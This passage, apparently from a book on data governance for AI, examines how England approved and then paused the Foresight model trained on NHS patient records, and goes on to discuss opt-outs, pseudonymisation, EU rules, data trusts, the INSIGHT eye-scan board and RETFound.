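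Existing organisations could still speak for some of the people in a corpus. A language organisation, for example, could set terms for using an archive of the language's speakers. A dementia charity would have a weaker claim over the carers' forum post, because neither the father nor his daughter chose the charity to give permission for them.

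## Patient records used to train an AI model: Foresight in England

English law makes each general practice (family doctors' surgery) responsible for the records it holds. Doctors therefore have a stronger claim to speak about those records than a dementia charity has to speak about a forum post, although patients did not elect them either. In May 2025, doctors' representatives persuaded NHS England, which runs the health service, to pause Foresight, an AI model that researchers were training on the records of about 57 million people. Nobody had asked those people for consent. NHS England had allowed the project under an arrangement for Covid-19 research, without review by the independent groups that usually advise on data requests.

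### Section 251 and the national opt-out

Doctors in England have a duty of confidentiality to their patients, established by court rulings. Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 lets the government set that duty aside for medical purposes, including research, if this would improve care or serve the public interest. This permission, called Section 251 support, is the English form of a consent waiver. Researchers apply for it to the Health Research Authority, a public body. The Authority's Confidentiality Advisory Group, which includes clinicians and lay members, advises on whether to grant it. An ethics board must also approve the study.

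Researchers cannot get this support if they could reasonably achieve their purpose in another way, for example by asking patients or using anonymous data. The English Act explicitly mentions cost as a consideration, whereas the American advisers thought that cost alone should not justify a waiver. Section 251 lifts only the duty of confidentiality, so researchers must still comply with data protection law.

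English reviewers can look closely at the position of people who cannot be asked, as they did with a plan to study deaths among former professional footballers. The Advisory Group for Data advises NHS England on requests for its data. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the minutes of the group's meeting on 5 June, records that the researchers had promised to leave a player out if his family got in touch. The group wanted them to consider how families would hear about the study. It also wanted players to receive a leaflet and have a chance to opt out before NHS England released any data. It noted that section 251 support would not cover anyone whose record the researchers matched by mistake. The group thought the study potentially valuable but did not support the application at that stage.

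Since 2018, anyone in England has also been able to refuse in advance by registering a national data opt-out, which stops health and care organisations from using their confidential information for research and planning. The opt-out usually applies when researchers rely on section 251. It does not apply if the patient has agreed to the particular study, the law requires the disclosure, or there is an overriding public interest. It also does not cover anonymised data or work on communicable diseases and other risks to public health, and both of these exceptions matter for Foresight.

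Patients can register an older objection, the Type 1 opt-out, with their GP practice. It stops the practice from sharing their identifiable records for purposes other than their care. The practice does not control hospital records, so a patient who wants to keep both sets of records out of research needs both opt-outs.

### What happened to care.data

The national opt-out resulted from the failure of care.data, a scheme to copy records from every general practice in England into a central database and link them to hospital records. In January 2014 NHS England sent a leaflet to households. The leaflet did not name care.data or include an opt-out form, and in a BBC poll the following month fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving it. Newspapers then reported that a society of actuaries had obtained years of hospital records and used them in work on insurance pricing.

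NHS England postponed the scheme that February and abandoned it in July 2016, when Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, published a review recommending a new opt-out. By then the health service's information centre had admitted it had not acted on about 700,000 objections from patients.

Even a working opt-out would have left the question of anonymised data unresolved. While ministers were considering Caldicott's review, HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, reported that campaigners accused the health service of ignoring opt-outs. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had looked at how the information centre, by then renamed NHS Digital, anonymised hospital data. It found that NHS Digital followed the ICO's code of practice but stressed that the code was only a guide and that organisations had to decide for themselves whether data were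 anonymous.

The care.data scheme had a legal basis, and linked records are useful for research. It failed mainly because many patients first heard about it from its critics and officials could not convincingly explain who would get the data. When the pandemic began, England still had no research database of GP records from nearly every practice. NHS Digital built one within weeks in 2020, for Covid-19 purposes only, and doctors' organisations supported it on that condition.

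### How Foresight works

Like the models that Epic's researchers trained on American hospital records, Foresight learns to predict the next event in a patient's history. Researchers at University College London and King's College London built it on Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Foresight's vocabulary consists of codes rather than words, with about 40,000 for diagnoses, operations, medicines and other events, according to *Foresight-SDE*, a summary of the project.

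From a record showing diabetes, a statin prescription, a Covid-19 vaccination and then a chest infection, the model can estimate how likely the patient is to be admitted to hospital within the next year. *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of slides from the project, explains that the model can do the same for any other event in its vocabulary and for any point in the future. The researchers hoped to forecast demand for hospital beds, find patients at high risk, and simulate what would have happened if patients had received a different treatment. The simulation is the most ambitious of these aims, because a model that predicts well from past records may still be wrong about the effect of changing a treatment.

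An earlier version was trained on data from 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital. The national version used data from 57 million people, roughly the population of England, according to the launch publicity, but from 51 million patients, with 13 billion events, according to the project summary. The higher figure is probably the number of people whose data the researchers could use. Becaris Publishing reports that the events dated from November 2018 to December 2023 and included GP consultations, hospital admissions, prescriptions and vaccinations. More than half a million people die in England each year, so the records almost certainly included many patients who had died before training began.

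Training took place in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a computer system where approved researchers can analyse records without taking copies away. Before researchers can export results, staff check that the results do not reveal anything about individuals. (UK Biobank's platform had no such check when users exported participants' data.) Large models need many graphics processors working together, and the environment had none, so the technology companies Amazon Web Services and Databricks supported the installation of its first cluster. According to the slides, industry partners could not see the data or the model and had no influence over the research questions.

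Patients stood to gain more from Foresight than people usually do from AI training on their data, because the health service that treats them would have been its main user. That helps to justify the project's aim, but it does not determine who had the authority to approve the project.

### Who approved it

The researchers obtained the GP records through a 2020 agreement between a consortium of universities and NHS Digital, which later merged with NHS England. Health Data Research UK, a charity that promotes research on health records, led the consortium's programme through a centre it runs with funding from the British Heart Foundation. The programme originally studied the relationship between Covid-19 and heart disease.

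Independent advisers reviewed the agreement eight times between June 2020 and November 2022. A Professional Advisory Group, which included members of the two main organisations of family doctors, advised on it in June 2020 and July 2021. Individual projects then went to the programme's own oversight board. In *NHS*, a written answer to the House of Lords, the health minister Baroness Merron (2025) stated that NHS England had a representative on that board and that no project could proceed unless both the representative and the board approved it.

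Ten days later, Merron (2025) confirmed in a second written answer, *Medical Records*, that neither AGD nor its predecessor had reviewed individual projects. The answer lists 71 projects, most with fairly narrow titles on subjects such as gestational diabetes or the use of heart scans during the pandemic. Foresight is listed as "a generative artificial intelligence model of patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic".

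The doctors' advisory group had last considered the agreement in 2021 when the Foresight project began in 2023, according to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO by the campaign group medConfidential. The complaint quotes NHS England's description of its procedure, under which any application involving GP data also goes to the doctors' group. medConfidential found no mention of Foresight in the public minutes from before the launch. The Confidentiality Advisory Group also seems to have had no part in the decision, because the project relied on the pandemic rules and de-identified records instead of section 251.

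Some people outside the research team looked at the project. An ethics board had approved the programme as a whole, and the launch publicity mentioned members of the public who helped review and approve projects. Those contributors may have asked good questions, but few patients could have known they existed.

In 2020 it made sense to approve a programme and leave the details to a board, because the delay from sending every question about a new disease through several committees could have led to deaths. By 2023 that reason was much weaker, and Foresight differed from the studies the original reviewers had in mind. Someone reading the agreement in 2020 could judge the risk of researchers comparing death rates among heart patients, but had no reason to consider whether a large model might retain parts of the records it learned from.

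### Why doctors objected

The researchers announced the project in May 2025. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the professional body for GPs, then said they had not known about it. Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns* summarises a letter in which their joint IT committee questioned whether the project was lawful. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the ICO.

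In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, David Wrigley of the BMA said it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct procedures and met patients' expectations. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, stressed that family doctors are data controllers, which means they decide why and how to use personal data and are legally responsible for using it properly. The RCGP (2025) said its members wanted to be sure nobody was using patients' data beyond the agreed scope, "in this case to train an AI programme".

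Doctors also have a stake in keeping control of patient records. Sana Ali, a London GP trainee, described with concern a proposal to move that control from clinicians to politicians in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (October 2026). The complaint about Foresight did not depend on the argument over who controls records, because doctors had handed over the records for a stated purpose and were entitled to ask whether it had changed.

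NHS England paused the project on 29 May, and the news became public in early June. NHS England told Pulse that privacy was central to the project, that strict controls were in place, and that its data protection officer would carry out a review. At the AGD meeting on 5 June, its representative said NHS England had already told the researchers not to start new projects under the agreement. medConfidential presents this as a response to the complaints, but the minutes do not give a reason.

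It is harder than either side suggests to decide whether Foresight was really Covid-19 research. medConfidential complains that the launch publicity barely mentioned that the model was restricted to such research. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, a version of the press release, does emphasise predicting heart attacks and new diagnoses, and preventing illness generally. However, Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported the restriction at the launch, and the project's slides included it, so the researchers had evidently not kept it secret.

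Such a restriction is hard to apply to a general model. When researchers study whether Covid-19 raises the risk of a stroke, the purpose determines which records they need and what they learn from them. Foresight, however, learned to predict every kind of event in the records. The researchers could restrict their later tests to Covid-19, but by then the model would have learned just as much about cancer or depression.

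### What the advisory group decided about the other projects

Eight more projects were waiting for approval when NHS England stopped accepting new ones, and it asked its Advisory Group for Data (AGD) for advice on each. The group's main test was whether Covid-19 was central enough to the work. It supported four projects and opposed four (NHS England, *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)*, 2025, minutes for 12 June).

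| Subject of the project | Advice | Main comment |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease and cancer in people with severe mental illness | For | Covid-19 could be a secondary aim, but the project was within scope |
| Dental visits to emergency departments | Against | Covid-19 not central enough |
| Care of patients with an irregular heartbeat | For | Could inform national policy |
| Stroke and dementia | For | Should focus on the effects of Covid-19 |
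| Medicines for stroke survivors | Against | Covid-19 not central enough |
| Simulation of how doctors detect and manage aortic disease | Against | Covid-19 an addition to a wider project |
| Heart attack care for people with kidney disease and frailty | For | Should remove references to future research |
| Hospital and ambulance use in the last year of life | Against | Purpose too broad |

Two members supported each of the projects on dental visits, stroke medicines and aortic disease, so informed people could disagree about them. The group also asked whether any of the eight projects would use AI. Several would produce models, and the group advised the data controller to find out what would happen to those models after the projects ended. It noted that other researchers might struggle to check the models because the training data would not be readily available once the programme closed.

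medConfidential told the ICO that the programme's board had already approved all eight and that AGD did not support the majority. Both statements go beyond the minutes. AGD opposed exactly half, and at the meeting a week earlier NHS England had described the projects as still under review by the consortium. The board might have rejected some of them itself. Even so, four out of eight is a poor result for projects that had got that far in a programme restricted to Covid-19.

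The teams later rewrote their proposals to meet the standard, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, and AGD advised NHS England to check any future changes carefully. Foresight never went to the group. Because it can predict any of 40,000 kinds of event, it seems open to the same objection as the aortic simulation, but a narrower plan for using it might have passed.

### The complaint and the replies

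In a July 2025 complaint to the ICO, medConfidential accused Health Data Research UK of deceiving the public and deciding for itself who could use patients' records. It argued that the charity was therefore acting as a data controller without having that role. NHS England's public register did not list Foresight separately, and it listed the agreement as not allowing sub-licensing.

According to medConfidential, Health Data Research UK argued in its defence that it was not a data controller and that NHS England made all the decisions. Merron's account of the NHS England representative's veto supports at least part of this. medConfidential also reports that the ICO accepted the defence, found that NHS England was the controller, and accepted that Foresight was a Covid-19 project because NHS England had accepted it. In the same article, medConfidential says the ICO found that the researchers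 had not followed NHS England's rules.

These accounts of the ICO's conclusions come from the party that complained, and medConfidential itself notes that the investigation report does not seem to be public. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in its disclosure log, records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it. The review by NHS England's data protection officer has had no visible result beyond the continuing pause.

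In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint about the model, now called Foresight-E. The preprint gives an address at Health Data Research UK for anyone seeking access to the data, and credits a senior figure there with coordinating approvals. medConfidential sees this as proof that the charity misled the regulator. The evidence is weak, because an organisation can answer enquiries and coordinate approvals while somebody else makes the decisions.

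The dispute does show how hard it would have been for a patient to find out who was responsible. The patient's practice controlled the original record, NHS England held the pandemic copy, a charity ran the research programme, and the agreement named 16 universities as data controllers.

### Whether pseudonymised records are personal data

The records were pseudonymised. NHS England had removed names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers, but a code linked all of one patient's events because the model needed whole histories to learn from. The researchers and NHS England instead called the records de-identified, the British Heart Foundation called them anonymous, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called them anonymised.

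medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three children. NHS England removes the children's dates of birth, but the dates on which she gave birth remain in her own record, and together they almost certainly match nobody else. A rough calculation supports this. About 1,600 babies are born in England on an average day, so one birthday narrows the search to about 1,600 mothers. Few of those women, perhaps one or two, will also have given birth on a particular day a couple of years later. A friend who remembers two birthdays could therefore come close to identifying the record, and then read the rest of it.

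Researchers in the secure environment would break their agreement by looking someone up in this way, and they could not easily take the record with them. These safeguards make identification less likely, but they do not make the data anonymous. ZME Science quotes Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, as accepting that with data this rich, nobody can completely rule out a person being identified.

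Under ICO guidance, which medConfidential quotes, pseudonymised data are still personal data. NHS England's register nevertheless described many datasets as anonymised in line with the ICO's code, meaning the older one from 2012. A 2026 judgment may weaken NHS England's position. In a case about a cyber-attack on a retailer, the Court of Appeal ruled that the test is whether the data controller can identify the people in the data, not whether the attacker can, according to the law firm Bevan Brittan (2026). If NHS England controlled the Foresight data and could link the codes back to patients, the same reasoning would make the data personal in its hands. However, the case concerned the duty to keep data secure, so it does not directly decide how the law treats a researcher who sees only the codes.

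If the records are anonymous, neither data protection law nor the national opt-out applies to them. If they are personal data, patients are entitled to information about how the records are used, and the controller needs a legal basis and has to respect the purpose for which it collected them. The law does allow research on personal data without consent, so classifying the records as personal data would not by itself make Foresight unlawful.

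By 2026 the disagreement had apparently narrowed. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) claims that the health department, the preprint's authors, Health Data Research UK and the ICO all now accept that the records are personal data.

Patients with a Type 1 opt-out kept their GP records out of Foresight, but their hospital visits and vaccinations could still go in. The national opt-out did not apply. medConfidential, which is usually sceptical of NHS England, considers this legitimate for genuine pandemic research. But a patient who registered the national opt-out to avoid medical research would have been surprised that an AI model was training on their hospital records. ZME Science reports that nobody can remove one person's record from the trained model, so objecting afterwards would not have helped.

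### Whether the trained model may leave

At the launch, the researchers promised that the model would stay where the data were. The NIHR Maudsley Biomedical Research Centre (2025) stated that both the model and the data would remain "under strict NHS control". According to the project's slides, so would the model's predictions. In July 2025 medConfidential understood that the model was in a locked folder in the secure environment.

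A trained model is hard to release safely because staff cannot check it as they check ordinary results. Before a researcher exports a table, staff can find and remove cells that describe only two or three patients. A model is a file containing several gigabytes of numbers that staff cannot interpret, and language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Researchers could try to extract patients' histories from the model and report how often they succeeded, but a failed attempt would not prove that a better one would also fail.

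medConfidential argues that only knowledge should leave. Its example is RECOVERY, a British trial which found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, helped some patients with severe Covid-19. Doctors could read the result, question it and change their prescriptions, and nobody needed to export the trial's records. The group thinks researchers should use models like Foresight to find patterns of that kind, test them in the secure environment and publish them.

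This would protect patients well but give up much of what the researchers wanted. A model that estimates an individual's risk is useful only if it can read that individual's record. A compromise would be to keep the model in a system under NHS control, let hospitals send it records, and return only the predictions. The NHS would have to guard against people sending the model carefully chosen records to learn about its training data, and regulators would have to treat the system as a medical product. The preprint calls for real-time use in care, but says this will require transparent governance, public engagement and rigorous evaluation in clinical settings.

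There is little evidence yet of how well the national model works. The researchers had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, and tested their predictions of outcomes directly and indirectly related to Covid-19. NHS England paused the project before the researchers had asked to export the results, so the preprint describes the tests but includes no results that staff had checked for release. medConfidential therefore argues that the 2025 publicity had no basis. That seems too strong, since the researchers mostly wrote about what the model "could" do and had already tried an earlier version in two NHS trusts. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* is more open to the criticism because it describes benefits that the model "demonstrates".

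In July 2026 that case study still carried a notice that the project was paused. medConfidential confirmed the pause after the preprint appeared and noted that nobody had submitted Foresight to AGD. The group also claims that Health Data Research UK has applied to move its work on patients' data to a smaller secure environment in Wales.

The government has loosened the original restriction on the pandemic GP records. In November 2025, MediFormatica's *joint GP IT committee* page reported that the health department was planning a legal direction called "GP Data for Consented Research", which would allow research unrelated to Covid-19. Ministers signed it in 2026 so that UK Biobank could receive its volunteers' records. Because the title refers to consented research, the direction does not obviously help Foresight, whose patients never volunteered. medConfidential warns in *Why the Biobank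 breaches matter to you* (2026) that ministers can now reuse the data as they choose. That may overstate what the direction permits, but doctors supplied the records in 2020 for one purpose and the government has since added another.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Union addresses many of these questions in the European Health Data Space Regulation, which came into force in March 2025. Most of its rules on research will apply from March 2029. They require hospitals and other holders of health data to make the data available for permitted purposes, which explicitly include training and testing AI systems. Companies as well as universities can apply for access. The regulation forbids anyone to use the data for advertising, or to refuse people insurance or offer them worse terms.

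Each country will have a health data access body that issues permits. Applicants will normally get anonymised data, and those who ask for pseudonymised records will have to explain why they need them. Permit holders will work in a secure environment and may download only non-personal data. The access body must publish information about the permits it issues, so a project like Foresight would have its own public entry instead of appearing in a consortium's list.

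Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. Unlike a Type 1 opt-out, this one covers hospital records as well as family doctors' records. Opting out does not affect permits that the access body has already issued, and a country may pass a law that overrides opt-outs for certain important public purposes.

The regulation would have fixed the most obvious weakness in the approval of Foresight, because legislators have openly permitted AI training and a public body must consider each application. It is less clear about whether a trained model may leave the secure environment. That depends on whether the model counts as non-personal data, and an access body would face the same technical uncertainty as NHS England.

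Governments also have until 2029 to tell some 450 million Europeans that they can opt out, and NHS England's experience in 2014 suggests that a leaflet will not be enough. Patients who die before the opt-out becomes available will not be able to use it, however well governments publicise it.

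## Data trusts

Nobody involved in Foresight had the sole job of acting for the patients whose records trained the model. A data trust would give that job to independent trustees, who manage data, or people's legal rights over data, and owe duties to the people the data concern. Several organisations have tried to set one up since 2018, but most of what they called data trusts were not legally trusts.

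### Trust law applied to data

A trust begins when one person, the settlor, hands property to another, the trustee, to manage for somebody else, the beneficiary. Suppose a grandmother leaves £50,000 to a solicitor for her grandchildren's education. The solicitor becomes the legal owner of the money but has to spend it on the grandchildren according to her terms. If he buys himself a car with it, they can take him to court. The grandchildren never had to agree to the trust, and some of them may not have been born when it began.

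The solicitor has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally in another person's interest. This is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. He can charge for his work, but he cannot otherwise profit from the trust or let his interests conflict with the grandchildren's. In a dispute, he has to show that he acted properly, so the grandchildren don't have to prove misconduct.

In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), Delacroix and Lawrence proposed that people pool their data rights in trusts. Each member would usually be both a settlor and a beneficiary. European data protection law already provides these rights, which include getting a copy of one's data, moving it to another company and having it deleted. Individuals seldom use them. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which some large organisations reported never receiving a request for a copy, although the right had existed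 for over fifteen years. A social network would hardly notice one member leaving over a change to its terms, but it would probably negotiate with trustees who could move two million members' data to a rival.

Members would choose between trusts with different terms. One might give health data to university researchers for free, another might look for the highest price, and a third might share almost nothing. Anyone who disliked a trust's decisions could switch to another.

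Lawyers advising the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, concluded that data cannot be trust property. Delacroix and Lawrence answered that the trust would hold rights, not data. When a trustee opens a bank account for a beneficiary, for example, the trust property is the right to be paid by the bank, not any particular banknotes. This is a good answer wherever the law gives people rights over their data, but it makes a trust only as strong as those rights. In 2019, Delacroix and Lawrence thought legislators would have to change the law before people could assign these rights to a trustee. The right to move data also covers only what a person provided to a company under a contract or with consent, so it would not help against a developer that had scraped a forum.

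The American law professor Jack Balkin suggested a simpler arrangement, in which companies that hold people's data would accept fiduciary duties towards those people. Delacroix and Lawrence object that a company cannot be loyal to its users while trying to make as much money as possible from their data for its shareholders. The same objection would apply to an AI developer that offered to act as trustee for the people whose data it uses for training.

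### Cooperatives, charities and looser uses of the term

The Open Data Institute's *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people* acknowledges that people use the same term for different approaches. A 2017 review for the British government used "data trust" for a standard set of terms under which organisations could share data with AI developers. PIONEER, a British research hub for emergency care data, has a Data Trust Committee of citizens who advise on whether the hub should support requests for data, according to *Infrastructure and operating processes of PIONEER*. Neither arrangement has a trustee who owes a duty of loyalty to the people whose data is shared.

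In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation and usually elect its board. MIDATA, a Swiss example, lets members store copies of their health data and decide which studies can use them. Members hold a cooperative to account by voting, so someone who never joined has no vote. A trust is accountable to its beneficiaries through the courts, and a person can be a beneficiary without knowing that the trust exists.

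A charity can also hold data, but its trustees owe their fiduciary duties to the charity's purpose. UK Biobank is a charitable company whose directors are charity trustees. Pasquarelli, a consultant who worked with the Open Data Institute, describes it as an example of independent fiduciary stewardship. Its purpose is health research, so if a volunteer would prefer researchers to do less with her data, the directors can reasonably put the research first. The trustees of a trust set up for the volunteers would have to start from the volunteers' interests.

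### Toronto and the pilots

The best-known data trust was proposed for Toronto and never set up. In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public agency, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a new district on about five hectares of lakefront. Sensors in the streets would, for example, detect pedestrians so that traffic lights could give slow walkers more time. Nobody can ask every passer-by for consent, so Sidewalk proposed an independent Urban Data Trust to decide which organisations, including Sidewalk, could collect data in public places and on what terms. The trust would have controlled these organisations through contracts. Sidewalk's 2019 plan acknowledged that it would not be a trust in the legal sense, which meant that passers-by would have had no trustee to sue.

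Critics objected that a company was designing its own regulator, and Ontario's privacy commissioner questioned how the new body would fit with existing privacy law. In October 2019 Sidewalk dropped the proposal in an agreement with Waterfront Toronto that left data governance to public bodies and existing law. The company abandoned the whole district in May 2020 and blamed economic uncertainty during the pandemic. The data trust had already failed by then, mainly because Sidewalk could not explain why a body it had invented should decide for the public.

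The Open Data Institute ran three short pilots in Britain between late 2018 and spring 2019, with government support. One covered how conservation groups could pool photographs and sound recordings to train software that recognises illegally traded wildlife. The others covered data on food waste, and data on parking and energy use in the London borough of Greenwich. The pilots were studies of whether a trust would help, and none created a working one. They also dealt mostly with data that organisations held, so they provided little evidence about whether individuals would hand their rights to a trustee.

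The Data Trusts Initiative (2021), a research programme that Delacroix and Lawrence helped to lead, kept their original idea of pooling individuals' rights. It later funded three pilots. One was for residents of Brixham, an English fishing town, and another was for families in a planned study of Scottish babies. The third explored whether a trust could persuade patients who had opted out of sharing their GP records to opt back in. The teams consulted people and worked on designs, but none of the pilots is known to have led to a trust whose trustees exercise members' legal rights.

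A 2021 survey for the Global Partnership on AI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* helps to explain why. Researchers questioned 45 people who ran data trusts and similar projects or worked on related topics. The projects reviewed typically performed four or five of the six functions the partnership expects of a data trust. Many could pool data and set rules for its use, but the trustees' role proved hard to put into practice. Without that role, a data trust is much like any other organisation with a data-sharing policy.

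### INSIGHT and its advisory board

INSIGHT, a British collection of eye scans and linked clinical records, is the case closest to AI training. It grew out of research that Moorfields Eye Hospital in London began with the AI company DeepMind in 2016, according to the hospital's *INSIGHT*. Moorfields and University Hospitals Birmingham founded it in 2019. Its other partners were the University of Birmingham, Roche, Google Health and a charity for people with macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. By July 2025 it held about 35 million images, according to the Health Research Authority's *INSIGHT*.

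The hospitals collected the images during ordinary care and did not ask patients for specific consent to research. University Hospitals Birmingham argues in its privacy notice that it didn't need to, because NHS staff anonymise the data before researchers use them. INSIGHT leaves out anyone who has registered a national data opt-out, as *A Datasheet for the INSIGHT Birmingham, Solihull, and Black Country Diabetic Retinopathy* explains. Living patients who knew about the opt-out could therefore use it to keep their data out of INSIGHT, whereas it did not let them refuse the use of their data in Foresight.

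INSIGHT also has a Data Trust Advisory Board, which the Open Data Institute helped design. Its members include patients, other members of the public and people with experience of health research. INSIGHT staff first check that an application is legal and technically feasible. The board then recommends that the hospitals grant it, grant it with conditions, defer it until the applicant provides more information, or deny it. The hospitals make the final decision.

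The members wrote their own criteria. Pasquarelli describes how each of them voted for up to ten from a long list, and eight criteria received enough votes:

1. Is there a clear audit trail of how the applicant uses and publishes the data?
2. Is there a clear benefit to clinical care, social care or public health?
3. Does the project pose a significant risk to privacy?
4. Will the applicant link the data to other datasets, and if so, has it considered the risks?
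5. Are its plans for reducing the risks realistic and sufficient?
6. Did it take account of the views of patients or the public when designing the project?
7. Does the project strike a good balance between public good, scientific discovery and value?
8. Will the outcome disadvantage any group or individual?

The last question covers harms to groups, which many American ethics boards would leave out of their review.

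Some evidence suggests that the board's advice mattered. In December 2021 Moorfields signed INSIGHT's first data licence with a company. The licence was non-exclusive, so other researchers could still apply for the same images. Health Data Research UK's *INSIGHT eye hub* (2022) partly credits the board's recommendation for this. The account is not independent of the hub, and it does not name the company or say how much it paid.

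Despite its name, the board was not legally a trust, as its designers acknowledged. The hospitals remained legally responsible for the data, and the Open Data Institute did not think it appropriate to remove that responsibility or to impose a fiduciary duty on the board's members. The members signed a memorandum of understanding instead. A patient who thought the board had failed her could complain, but she could not sue its members as a beneficiary. The board's first chair came from the macular degeneration charity, one of INSIGHT's partners. That may have caused no trouble, because the charity wants good eye research as much as the patients do, but a trustee would have had to be careful about such a link.

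### RETFound

*A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* (Zhou, Chia and colleagues, 2023) describes RETFound, a foundation model that researchers at Moorfields and University College London trained on 1.6 million images of the retina. About 88% of the images came from 37,401 patients with diabetes whom Moorfields had seen between 2000 and 2022, or roughly 39 images per patient. The patients' average age was 64.5, so some of them had very probably died before the training.

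The training software hid most of each image, and the model learned to fill in the missing parts. In doing so, it learned what blood vessels, nerves and signs of disease look like without doctors labelling any images. Other researchers can adapt the model to a particular disease with far fewer labelled images than they would otherwise need. Adapting it with a set of 1,000 images takes a little over an hour on one processor.

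RETFound diagnosed eye diseases well, and it could also estimate from an eye photograph whether someone would develop heart failure within three years. It scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For strokes it scored 0.75 on Moorfields patients but only about 0.59 on UK Biobank volunteers, so its predictions about the rest of the body were still unreliable. Even so, someone who had her eyes checked at Moorfields would probably not have expected her images to help software predict other people's strokes.

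Researchers can get the images only by applying to INSIGHT, because of what Zhou and colleagues call "the risk of reidentification", but the trained model is public. A model is much less revealing than the images, but the paper does not report any test of whether someone could recover a patient's image from it. Releasing the model also limits what the board can do. INSIGHT can license a dataset for a fixed period and require researchers to report how they used it, but nobody can recall a model that other hospitals have already downloaded or review every use they adapt it for.

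It is unclear whether the board ever considered RETFound. Zhou and colleagues cite ethics committee approval and section 251 support, the English consent waiver, both from 2018. They do not mention the board, which was due to start reviewing applications in 2021. The later paper *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* states that the waiver covered AlzEye, a Moorfields study that links eye images to hospital records. The team used AlzEye to test RETFound's predictions. The researchers may not have needed to apply to INSIGHT if their existing approvals covered the training images.

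Moorfields nevertheless lists the model among INSIGHT's breakthroughs, and says on the same page that the board scrutinises each application for data. A reader could easily assume that patients had approved RETFound. The paper's last author, Pearse Keane, is also INSIGHT's contact in the Health Research Authority's 2025 record. It is normal for the doctor who knows a dataset best to do research with it, but trustees with a duty of loyalty would have had to judge his project as they would an outsider's.

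INSIGHT has since taken more care over access in at least one project. In a 2025 collaboration with the drug discovery company Insitro to develop another foundation model, only INSIGHT's own researchers were to have access to the patient data (Modern Retina, 2025). A planned successor to RETFound will be harder to govern. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Quest to build the first medical AI foundation model* describes a dataset of over 100 million retinal photographs from more than 65 countries, and a board of British patients could hardly claim to speak for everyone in it.

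### The Mozilla Data Collective

The Mozilla Data Collective, which the foundation behind the Firefox browser launched in November 2025, is an exchange where communities offer datasets to AI developers. It began with more than 30,000 hours of speech in 300 languages that over a million people had contributed to Mozilla, according to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025). The owner of a dataset can restrict who uses it and for what purpose, much as Te Hiku does with its Māori recordings. The owner can also set a price and keep all of it, and the buyer pays Mozilla an extra 5%.

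In May 2026 the Mozilla Foundation (2026) announced that the Mozilla Data Collective had become a separate organisation based in Britain. Dataset owners can now require developers to request access. The foundation described payments as "upcoming", although it had said at the launch that communities could sell their datasets (*Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data is created*, 2025). The collective's founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, calls the aim "fair value exchange" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but it is too early to tell how much money communities will receive.

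The exchange runs on contracts, set out in Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025), rather than on trust law. This makes it quick to set up and lets it work across borders. But whoever uploads a dataset sets the terms, and they may not be the person whose voice is in it. If a radio station uploads interviews from the 1970s, it can set a price, and the people it interviewed may never know. A trustee for those people would have to consider whether the sale was good for them.

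### People who cannot join a trust

To create a trust, a settlor must have something to put in it and choose to put it there. The daughter who wrote the carers' forum post could in principle place her copyright and data protection rights in a trust, if someone found her and the law allowed it. Her father is dead, so he cannot make that choice. British data protection law covers only living people, so he also has no rights under it for a trustee to exercise.

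Delacroix and Lawrence suggest assigning people who fail to choose a trust to a publicly funded default one, for much the same reason that some countries enrol workers in a pension. Because they see a danger of paternalism, they would make leaving very easy and frequently remind people that they can switch. Those safeguards suit people who are busy or uninterested, but don't help those who are dead or cannot be traced.

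Trusts already exist for people who cannot speak for themselves. Delacroix and Lawrence imagine someone placing her genetic data in a trust for the benefit of her children. Unreachable people lack a right worth holding in trust and a settlor with the authority to place it there, but a legislature could provide both. When someone in England dies without a will, a statute puts the estate in trust for the relatives, even though the dead person never asked for this. A similar statute could create a limited right over medical records that survives death, appoint trustees to exercise it, and require developers to get the trustees' agreement before training on the records.

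The statute would also have to set the terms of the trust. The grandmother's solicitor knows what loyalty requires because she told him to pay for education. Most dead patients left no instructions about AI, and they would not all have wanted the same thing. Trustees have to be fair to all their beneficiaries, so they could not simply follow the patients who liked research or those who valued privacy. Parliament could set a default, for example by permitting health research, forbidding advertising and honouring any objection on file. But Parliament would then have made the most important decisions, and the trustees would mainly enforce them.

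A public trustee would need less new institutional structure. England has had one since the early twentieth century, an official who can manage estates and trusts when nobody else suitable will. A government could make this office, or a new one like it, responsible for the data of unreachable people. The office would need staff who understand how developers train models, the power to inspect training data, and a steady budget. If licence fees funded the office, it would earn more each time it approved a licence. It would also need protection from ministers' influence, because a government that runs a health service and wants AI companies to invest would appoint the trustee who might have to refuse those companies.

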